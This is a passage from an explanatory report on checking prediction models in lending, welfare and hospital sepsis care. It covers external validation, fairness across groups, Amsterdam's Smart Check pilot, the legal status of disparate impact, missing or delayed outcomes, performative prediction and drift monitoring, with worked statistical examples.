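Some models do perform well at new sites. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports that Duke Health's Sepsis Watch had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.96 at four sites of a community health system in Ohio. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results from dozens of varied settings would be reassuring, but they still recommend a local study before a hospital starts using a model, and monitoring afterwards.

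A small hospital may be unable to do this. Someone has to connect the data, define the outcome and check the records, and there may still be too few cases to learn much. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. At that rate, one such hospital would need roughly one to two years to collect enough. With 51 cases, the average per hospital over that period, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a 95% interval of about 47% to 73%. Local training would be even harder, since the hospital would take about 20 years to see the 250,000 encounters that its parent system used.

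This is a good reason not to demand a full validation at every site, but the hospital can still do simpler tests that don't need many sepsis cases. A silent run of a few weeks can show whether inputs are missing, alerts are several times more frequent than expected, and the laboratory is fast enough. In Thailand, a few days of photographs would probably have revealed that the system was rejecting images.

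The hospital can also combine its own results with those from elsewhere. The AUCs at Wong and colleagues' four health systems average 0.87, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Suppose the small hospital measures 0.80, with a standard error of 0.05. That result is about as uncertain as a guess based on the other sites, so a reasonable estimate is halfway between the two, at about 0.84. As the hospital collects more cases, its own result should count for more. The weakness of this method is that the four health systems may all be unlike a small rural hospital.

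Shared testing would spread the cost. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading* describes a shared test in London, where researchers invited the makers of 25 retinal screening systems to have them tested on the same 202,886 screening visits. Only eight systems took part. Makers who expect a poor result have a reason to decline, so buyers may need to make participation a condition of purchase. A clinic with different cameras or patients would still have to check for itself whether those differences affect a system's performance.

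### What a good report contains

A hospital can use evidence from elsewhere only if the report describes where that evidence came from. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, lists what researchers should report: the source and dates of the data, who was eligible, how they defined the outcome and each input, why they chose the sample size, and how they handled missing values. The list also includes calibration and discrimination, with confidence intervals, and any differences in performance between groups or sites.

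Both Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues followed it. Readers of Wong and colleagues' study can therefore see that it left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, and judge what that would mean at their own hospital. Van Calster and colleagues also want access to the model itself so that others can test it. Getting access to proprietary models such as Epic's is difficult for anyone who isn't a customer.

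A fully reported study can still be flawed, and PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge whether flaws could have distorted the results. Its questions cover the participants and data, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis, and readers also judge whether the study fits their own patients and purpose. One long-standing PROBAST question is whether the outcome's definition excludes the model's inputs. The first Epic model would have raised concern here, because it took antibiotics as an input and also dated the start of sepsis by clinicians' interventions, including antibiotic orders.

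Such reviews can be discouraging. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* applied PROBAST to seven models that predict outcomes for patients with an infection caused by peritoneal dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure. The reviewers rated five at high risk of bias and two at unclear risk, partly because of how the developers had handled missing data and reported calibration. Only one model had been externally validated under the reviewers' strict definition, and three under a looser one, but nobody had yet tested any of them prospectively.

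## How is performance checked across the groups a model affects?

A model that performs well on average at a new site may still perform poorly for some groups there. The lender's model, for example, had an overall specificity of 90% but a much higher error rate among self-employed applicants. Disaggregated evaluation, which reports performance separately for each affected group, can reveal such gaps.

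### Choosing the groups and the error

The validator first asks which groups the model could harm and which it might work less well for. Some can be identified from discrimination law, such as those based on sex, race and age, and others from the model's inputs, such as the self-employed, whose monthly incomes vary. Some problems appear only when the validator combines characteristics. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the Gender Shades study, which tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or darker-skinned people overall.

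Which measure a validator should compare across groups depends on how the model's errors affect people. If a lender refuses loans to applicants the model flags as likely to default, the harm falls on those who would have repaid, so the validator should compare false-positive rates. In eye screening, someone whose disease is missed can lose their sight, so sensitivity matters more. If the lender sets interest rates from the model's probabilities, the validator should check calibration in each group. It's best to choose the measure before seeing the results, because anyone who tries a dozen can probably find one that shows a gap and one that doesn't.

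The validator also has to decide how much of the system to test. Barocas and colleagues point out that a face-identification system can identify only faces that other software has already detected. A test that uses only detected faces will miss detection failures, even if they are more common for some groups. But testing one component can help explain a gap in performance between groups. In a study of speech-recognition systems, researchers asked Black and white people to say the same words. The systems made more errors on Black speakers, and since the words were identical, the fault was probably in how the systems processed sound.

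### How certain are the rates?

The lender's false-positive rate is 32% for self-employed borrowers (95% interval about 25% to 38%) and 5% for other borrowers (95% interval about 3% to 6%). Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap.

The same test gives much weaker evidence about sensitivity. Suppose 12 of the 50 defaulters were self-employed and the model flagged 9 of them, or 75%. The interval around that figure runs from about 47% to 91%. The model flagged 26 of the other 38 defaulters, or 68%, so the validator can't tell whether it detects defaulters better in one group than in the other.

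For a sensitivity of *s* measured on *n* people who had the outcome, the approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*s* × (1 − *s*) / *n*)

A sensitivity of 80% measured on 40 defaulters has a margin of about 12 points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 250 defaulters, or 5,000 borrowers from that group if 5% of them default. Comparisons between groups are even less certain. If sensitivity is 80% in one group and 70% in another, with 40 defaulters in each, the 10-point gap has a margin of 19 points either way.

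Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a validator runs 20 independent comparisons at the 95% level and no real differences exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible disparities, from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis stated in advance. They consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory. A validator who finds an unexpected gap can treat it as a lead and check it on new data.

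Combining characteristics quickly makes the groups small. Two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups make 60 combinations, so the lender's 50 defaulters average fewer than one per combination. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many characteristics they combine. These limits keep the results manageable but leave the smallest groups unexamined.

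The usual ways of calculating intervals can also fail. In a bootstrap, the analyst draws many random samples from the test data, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the result varies. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable when groups are extremely small. For example, if a model catches all 8 of a group's defaulters, the catch rate will be 100% in every bootstrap sample, so the interval has no width, whereas an exact calculation gives an interval of 63% to 100%.

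Another approach is to use data from larger groups to help estimate performance in small ones. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. The estimate for older self-employed women, for instance, can draw on results for older people, self-employed people and women. *SureMap* (2024) also pools results from several organisations that have bought the same model. However, an estimate based mostly on larger groups may hide the unusual failure that the validator was looking for.

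### When nobody recorded the group

A validator often has no record of who belongs to which group. US rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants for personal loans about their race, for example. Analysts may then infer it from surname and address:

P(group given surname and area) ∝ P(group given surname) × P(area given group)

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and the rest to group B. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 10,000 members of group A and 1 in every 10,000 members of group B. Multiplying each group's surname share by its neighbourhood rate gives a ratio of 1.6 to 0.6, so the applicant has a 73% probability of belonging to group A. The calculation assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to where a person lives. Analysts can infer sex from first names in a similar way, but many names are common to both sexes.

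Wrong group labels can hide a real gap. Suppose the model wrongly flags 20% of creditworthy people in group A and 10% in group B, and a fifth of the people with each label actually belong to the other group. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's mistakes, the measured rates will be 18% and 12%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. But the two are often related. If the members of group A whom analysts mislabel mostly live in richer areas and have safer finances, those still labelled A will look worse off than the group as a whole, and the gap may look too large. The validator can estimate the labelling errors by asking a sample of people to volunteer their group, provided those who answer are not too different from those who don't.

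### When fairness measures conflict

Even with perfect records, a model can pass one fairness check and fail another. In 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Other researchers replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) showed that both findings could be true.

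The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags. It depends on the group's base rate *p*, which is the share of people who have the outcome, as well as on positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity, also called the true-positive rate (TPR):

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.6 and a TPR of 0.7 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 30% and 10%. In the first group, it flags 210 of the 300 people with the outcome. Those 210 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 140 of the 700 people without the outcome, or 20%. In the second group, it flags 70 of the 100 people with the outcome and about 47 of the 900 without it, or about 5%.

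Equalising the error rates moves the gap to positive predictive value. If the model had a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups, its positive predictive value would be 75% in the first and 44% in the second. Apart from useless cases, such as a model that flags nobody, the error rates and the predictive value can all match only if the groups have equal base rates or the model never wrongly flags anyone.

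In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. The tool wrongly flagged 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 23% of white ones, and it missed 28% of Black reoffenders and 48% of white ones. These figures imply similar positive predictive values (the share of flagged defendants who reoffended), of about 62% and 59%. Chouldechova argues that when a high score brings a harsher penalty, it may be right to balance the error rates, even if a score then means something different for each group. Since COMPAS counts arrests rather than crimes, the reoffending rates may partly reflect how police treat each group.

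### What does a gap mean?

A model's performance can differ between groups even when every prediction is as good as the available data allow. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) therefore argue, in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness.

Suppose a lender knows each applicant's true probability of default and refuses anyone at 10% or more. Group A has 900 applicants with a 2% risk and 100 with a 40% risk. Group B has 500 with an 8% risk and 500 with a 12% risk. Of the applicants who would have repaid, the lender refuses 60 of 942 in group A (6%) and 440 of 900 in group B (49%). The gap arises even though the probabilities are exactly right, because half of group B is just above the cut-off.

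The lender still has reason to address it. Better inputs, such as records of rent payments, might separate the safe applicants in group B from the risky ones. The lender could then approve many more people who would repay.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison to find out how much of a performance gap comes from differences in the mix of people. The validator weights some people in the whole population more heavily so that its mix of incomes, debts and other inputs matches the group's. If the model performs equally well on the group and on the reweighted population, the mix of inputs can account for the gap. If it doesn't, people with the same recorded inputs may have different risks depending on their group, which suggests that the inputs leave out something important.

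The researchers tried this on US census survey data, with one model predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 and another whether they had public health insurance. Differences in inputs accounted for more of the racial and ethnic gaps in the income model than in the insurance model. Adding race and ethnicity as inputs improved the insurance predictions for nearly all groups, but made less difference to the income predictions.

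A bad model can pass the controlled comparison. If the lender's records contain few farmers, its model may fit farm incomes badly. Because it makes the same bad predictions for anyone else with those inputs, the adjusted gap can disappear while the farmers still get poor decisions. The method also can't correct a bad target, as with the health model that predicted cost instead of illness. Both the ordinary and the controlled comparison can mislead when the records are unrepresentative, such as when a lender knows only how approved applicants behaved, unless the validator makes explicit assumptions about how people entered the data.

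Pfohl and colleagues recommend controlled comparisons alongside ordinary ones. The validator should also report the raw gap between groups, because an applicant who would have repaid is still denied the loan, whatever the statistical explanation for the gap.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can ask for bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which officials using an algorithm wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants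 or migrants' children, of child-benefit fraud.

The city gave reporters the model and its documentation, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the reporters instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals. Outsiders could therefore examine a public model in unusual detail, but they had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own results.

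The model was interpretable and used 15 inputs, including assets, past benefits and the number of addresses an applicant had on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases had the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population. The city admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgment.

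Lighthouse Reports gives the results of the original model under several definitions of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

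Dutch applicants fare worse on the second measure and non-Dutch applicants on the other three. The city chose the third because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But even if the two groups had been equal on that measure, the model would have flagged innocent non-Dutch applicants at a higher rate than innocent Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged about 26% of innocent Dutch applicants and 35% of innocent non-Dutch ones.

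The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

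To correct the model, the developers changed how much each training case counted. Among investigation-worthy cases, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and they did the reverse among the other cases. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of false positives. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did the gap in false-positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

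Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is a stronger claim than Chouldechova's result supports. The result rules out equality between groups on every measure at the same time, but a more accurate model might still narrow several of the gaps together.

The city also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, starting in late 2021. In response to the council's criticism, the developers reduced the number of inputs and dropped age. The council still advised the city in March 2022 to stop, writing that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens". It said that processing everyone's data this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, members also objected to the lack of transparency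 and democratic control. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the group was too emotional to ever approve it.

The council mainly objected to using the model at all, which better error rates could not have resolved. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, made the more technical objection that correcting the results for migrants as a whole would not ensure fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular neighbourhood. The city went ahead. It said in *Researchworthiness*, its public description of the model in the Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

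In the 2023 pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, and was little better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold for flagging was too low, because cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than in real life. The city could have raised the threshold, but a low threshold would not explain why the bias reversed.

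Openresearch.amsterdam instead reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The size of the pilot might explain part of the disagreement about bias. If the model had screened 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, chance could easily have produced that 22% difference. If it had wrongly flagged three times as many of each, 240 men and 294 women, the difference would still be 22%, but chance would be an unlikely explanation.

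De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted to test it for about another year, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

Stopping the model left the caseworkers' biases in place. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that returning to the old process was also a decision. A 2024 letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, describes a planned trial of random checks to see whether bias affects whom staff investigate. The city doesn't ask for or record applicants' religion or origin, which protects their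 privacy but makes it harder to check whether decisions are biased on those grounds.

### Should a statistical disparity carry legal weight?

In US law, disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral policy harms a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. A disparity alone doesn't usually decide the case, because the organisation can defend the policy by showing that it serves a real business need. The person complaining can then answer that a less harmful policy would serve that need as well.

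On 22 April 2026, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, with effect from 21 July. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency responsible for the Act has interpreted it as not authorising disparate impact claims. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

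The CFPB's argument rests mainly on the Act's wording. The agency concluded that "on the basis of" does not refer to an action's effects (KPMG, 2026). It also pointed out that the Supreme Court has not accepted disparate-impact claims under every anti-discrimination law (Winthrop & Weinstine, *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*). More generally, critics of disparate-impact liability argue that groups may differ in real risk, and that firms afraid of being sued may adjust decisions by race to make the numbers match across groups.

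Consumer advocates think the rule removes an important protection, and the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* says it guts the agency's fair-lending enforcement. Supporters of disparate-impact claims argue that intent is a poor test for a model's decisions, because a lender can exclude a group without meaning to and without using race as an input. Pfohl and colleagues' work gives a good reason not to treat a raw gap between groups as proof of discrimination, but the older legal test already let lenders explain a gap. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading. Home lenders may still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court ruled in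 2015 that the Act allows them.

Employment law is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute itself in 1991, so an agency can't remove it by changing a rule. An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but workers can still sue. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer's model selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 0.7, which is below that threshold. Because the test compares only selection rates, a model could pass it and still have very unequal error rates. Since July 2023, New York City has also required employers to conduct a bias audit if they screen people with AI.

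A lender that uses one model to approve personal loans and another to screen job applicants could face a disparate-impact claim over its hiring but, on the CFPB's reading, not over its loans.

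## How can a model be checked when outcomes are late, missing or changed by its use?

A validator can calculate an error rate only from recorded outcomes. A lender waits a year or more to learn whether a borrower will default, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It may also cause some defaults by charging high interest to people the model rates as risky. Each problem can make a poor model look sound, and each needs a different remedy.

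### Late outcomes

An early-warning measure can shorten the wait for outcomes. Suppose that 2% of the lender's past borrowers were 30 days behind after three months, and 5% defaulted within twelve. If 3% of this spring's borrowers are 30 days behind after three months, the lender can estimate nine months early that about 7.5% will default. This assumes that the ratio of defaults to borrowers who are behind at three months has not changed. If the lender has just introduced automatic payments, fewer borrowers will be late because they forgot. A larger share of those who are still late will be in financial trouble, so the estimate will be too low.

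The lender should also compare loans of the same age. A fast-growing lender has many loans that are only a few months old and have had little time to default, so its overall default rate can fall even while each year's borrowers default more often than the last year's.

### Refused applicants

Selective labels are a problem that arises when outcomes exist only for people whom an earlier decision let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court can see whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge releases them. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the same problem from his work advising a company on small loans. He could look up whether borrowers the model would have refused had repaid, but there were no loans to check for applicants whom the loan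 officers had refused and the model would have approved.

Without further assumptions, a validator can only calculate a range for the default rate among applicants a new model would approve when some of them were refused loans. Suppose the model would approve 700 applicants, of whom loan officers approved 600 and refused 100. If 30 of the 600 defaulted, the default rate among all 700 would be between 4% (30 defaults, if none of the other 100 would have defaulted) and 19% (130 defaults, if all of them would have).

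A lender can narrow the range by approving some applicants at random. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, did this with 1,967 applications, and *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used the results to test several remedies. Of the randomly approved loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of those the company approved normally. Testing a model only on normally approved loans typically gave an AUC that was wrong by about 0.12.

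Random approvals cost money. The hypothetical lender earns $1,000 on a good loan and loses $9,000 on a bad one, so an applicant with a 30% chance of default costs it $2,000 on average. With 200 such loans, it would lose $400,000 on average and could estimate the default rate to within about 6 percentage points either way. Applicants with a 12% chance of default cost only $200 each on average, but the lender would learn nothing about riskier applicants by lending to them. Default also harms borrowers, which is another reason to keep the experiment small.

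Reject inference is a cheaper approach, in which developers guess the missing outcomes and add them to the training data. The crudest version counts every refused applicant as a defaulter. At Monedo, this reduced the AUC on the random sample to 0.67, compared with 0.80 for a model that ignored refused applicants. The researchers' own method, which labels only refused applicants with very high or very low scores, achieved an AUC of 0.82. They concluded that reject inference has modest potential.

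Most versions assume that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with the same recorded details. This is false if loan officers refuse people because of something they noticed in conversation but didn't record. The Heckman model is meant to account for such hidden reasons by modelling approval and default together. But in Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations, it outperformed their method only when people overrode more than 20% of the scoring model's decisions.

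The gains were larger when the researchers used guessed outcomes to test a model than when they used them to train one. Their procedure takes each refused applicant's existing score as a probability of default, draws outcomes from those probabilities many times, and averages the results over approved and refused applicants together. It reduced the typical error in AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. Using an old model's scores to judge a new model is somewhat circular, but in simulations even badly distorted scores gave better estimates than ignoring the refused applicants. The real-world evidence comes from one lender with extremely high default rates, so a bank should check the method against the outcomes of some applicants it has approved at random.

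If the lender assigns applications to loan officers at random, the validator can also use differences in the officers' leniency to test the model. Suppose a lenient officer approves 900 of 1,000 applicants, and a strict one approves 700 of another 1,000, and 40 of those 700 default. The validator removes the 200 applicants the model ranks riskiest from the lenient officer's 900, which leaves 700. If 28 of those defaulted, the model chose better than the strict officer did. The comparison also requires the lenient officer to have approved nearly everyone the model would have approved.

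### Predictions that change what happens

Performative prediction occurs when a model's predictions influence the outcomes it predicts. For example, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out, a forecast of the fastest route can turn out wrong because so many drivers follow it that the road jams. An ordinary test measures a model's average error on a fixed set of cases. Here the cases depend on the model, so the quantity of interest is

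expected loss of model θ = average of ℓ(θ, *z*) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(θ)

where ℓ is the loss on one case and *D*(θ) is the distribution of cases once people are using θ. Records from before the model's introduction come from a different distribution.

A useful model can look wrong when people act on its predictions. Suppose a hospital model correctly estimates that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of sepsis without prompt treatment, and prompt treatment then prevents half of the cases. Only 20 patients develop sepsis, so the model appears to have predicted double the real risk. If developers retrain it on those records, it may stop flagging the kind of patients who had benefited from its warnings.

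A harmful model can also look accurate. Suppose 4% of a group of borrowers would default if they paid the lender's lowest interest rate. For each percentage point of predicted risk, the lender raises their interest rate enough to add half a percentage point to the default rate. If the model predicts that 4% will default, 6% do. After it is retrained on that result, it predicts 6%, and the actual rate rises to 7%. With repeated retraining, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 8%. The model is then perfectly calibrated for this group, although half of the defaults happen because its predictions led the lender to charge higher interest rates.

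*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence events, but that such predictions are often undesirable. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) raises the same concern about medicine. If doctors withhold a demanding treatment from patients predicted to do badly, those patients may well do badly as a result.

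To separate a model's accuracy from its effects, an organisation has to make some decisions without it. The lender could set interest rates without the model for a random 5% of approved borrowers and compare their default rate with that of other borrowers who had the same scores. It could also introduce the model at a few branches at a time, in random order, and compare branches with and without it in the same months. A staged rollout assumes that nothing else changes at a branch when the model arrives, and both designs assume that decisions about one group don't affect the other. These tests aren't worth the effort for every model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) suggests rating how strongly a model could change its environment and how severe the changes would be.

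A randomised trial can also avoid part of the selective-labels problem. Suppose the lender randomly divides 2,000 applicants into two equal groups, and loan officers see the model's scores for only one group.

| | Approved | Defaulted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers without scores | 800 | 40 | 200 |
| Officers with scores | 770 | 30 | 230 |

Because the division was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would default if approved. The officers with scores approved 10 fewer of these people, so they must have refused 10 more. They refused 30 more people in total than the officers without scores, so the other 20 would have repaid. The lender avoids $90,000 of losses and gives up $20,000 of profit. It can work this out without knowing which refused applicants would have repaid.

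In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024) applied this reasoning to a trial in which judges received a risk score for only some defendants. The scores did not improve the accuracy of the judges' decisions to impose cash bail. Replacing the judges with the score, or with a large language model, would have made classification worse. As D'Amour explains, the method assumes that seeing a score can affect the outcome only by changing the judge's decision. For a model that would decide alone, this kind of trial still gives only upper and lower limits on its performance.

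### Sepsis predictions made after treatment began

Clinicians' actions can distort a model's evaluation even if nobody acts on its predictions. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood tests and antibiotics, and those orders enter the records used as the model's inputs. If the model's score then rises, the increase may only reflect the doctor's suspicion. This is a form of label leakage, in which information about the answer gets into the inputs.

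Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect on the original Epic model, which had performed poorly in Michigan's earlier validation. They examined 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and took each patient's highest score up to each of three points in time. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff had begun to act.

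| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUC is slightly worse than chance. The middle row excludes everything after the official start of sepsis, but it can still include predictions made after staff had begun to act, which happened before the official start in 85% of sepsis cases. Some of the final drop may have other causes, since the model had less data early in a stay and a patient whose treatment began within hours had little time to reach a high score.

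Dutta and colleagues repeated the test on Epic's revised model at Mass General Brigham. The AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, so the revised model still had some ability to warn staff early. It did not fall when they kept only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. This second result offers limited reassurance because their definition of sepsis already dates its start from cultures or antibiotics.

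That definition may identify sepsis late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics, on average, 7 hours before the patient met the definition. The revised model's median warning of 3.4 hours could therefore come after many doctors would want to start treatment.

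### Watching for drift

While the lender waits for outcomes, it can check whether its applicants have changed. The most widely used measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). The validator sorts people into bins, such as bands of predicted risk, and compares the share in each bin now (actual) with the share when the developers built the model (expected):

PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

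| Risk band | Expected | Actual | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The total is about 0.06. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) discusses a rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and one above 0.25 means a substantial change. By that rule, this shift is not substantial. But if 2%, 5% and 10% of borrowers in the three bands default, the overall default rate has risen from 4.5% to 5.3%, which could matter a great deal to a lender with thin margins.

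A more serious weakness of the index is that it misses changes in default rates within bands. Suppose the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, but a recession doubles the default rate in every band, so that 9% of borrowers default instead of 4.5%. The PSI is exactly zero because every actual share equals its expected share. Such a change in default rates is a concept shift, and no measure based only on inputs or scores can detect it.

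The usual thresholds are also not adjusted for sample size. Even if nothing has changed, the PSI averages about (*B* − 1) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *B* is the number of bins and *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two samples. With 10 bins, 50 new cases and a very large original sample, that is 0.18. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with no drift and an alarm level of 0.2. The PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 cases, but on fewer than two days with batches of 200.

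In large samples, even a small shift in the data can be statistically significant. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) gives an example with 5,000 cases in each sample, in which a population stability index (PSI) of only 0.036 is far beyond what chance could explain. The validator therefore has to judge whether a shift is large enough to matter, as well as test whether it is real.

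A real change in the data may not mean that the people it describes have changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new company enters the market and checks everyone's credit file for its advertising, every applicant gains an enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody's finances have changed.

Drift alarms are therefore a weak guide to whether a model has got worse. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Bavil and colleagues (2024) monitored a chest X-ray model at a Canadian hospital group when COVID-19 arrived. Their detector, which used the images and the model's outputs, picked up the change, but the model's average AUC barely changed. They argue that such alarms are still useful for deciding when to collect fresh labels, and because an average over 14 conditions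 can hide a decline in one.

Retraining a model after every drift alarm can make it less accurate. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (Vaquet and Hinder, 2026) simulates models that restart learning from scratch at each alarm. Restarting helped when the drift was severe. When it was mild, models that kept learning from new data without restarting often did as well or better, and more false alarms were associated with significantly higher error in 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector. The paper also cites a 2026 study which found that drift increased errors only marginally on the real data sets it examined. The simulated models received outcomes continuously, which a lender can't, but an alarm is probably still a reason to investigate before retraining the model.

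### Adjusting, recalibrating or retiring a model

The Federal Reserve and OCC expect banks to consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model when its performance moves outside thresholds the bank has set. The bank should set those thresholds before it sees the results and base them on the consequences of the model's errors. For example, 20% more defaults than the model predicted might be tolerable if the model sorts applications into queues, but could cause heavy losses if it sets interest rates.

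The quickest response is an overlay, or manual adjustment. If a large local factory announces that it will close, the lender can add 3 percentage points to its workers' estimated default probabilities that day, before any of them miss a payment. Since the 3 points are a guess, the overlay should have an expiry date.

Recalibration uses recent outcomes to correct the probabilities while keeping the order of the scores. A common form is

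new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

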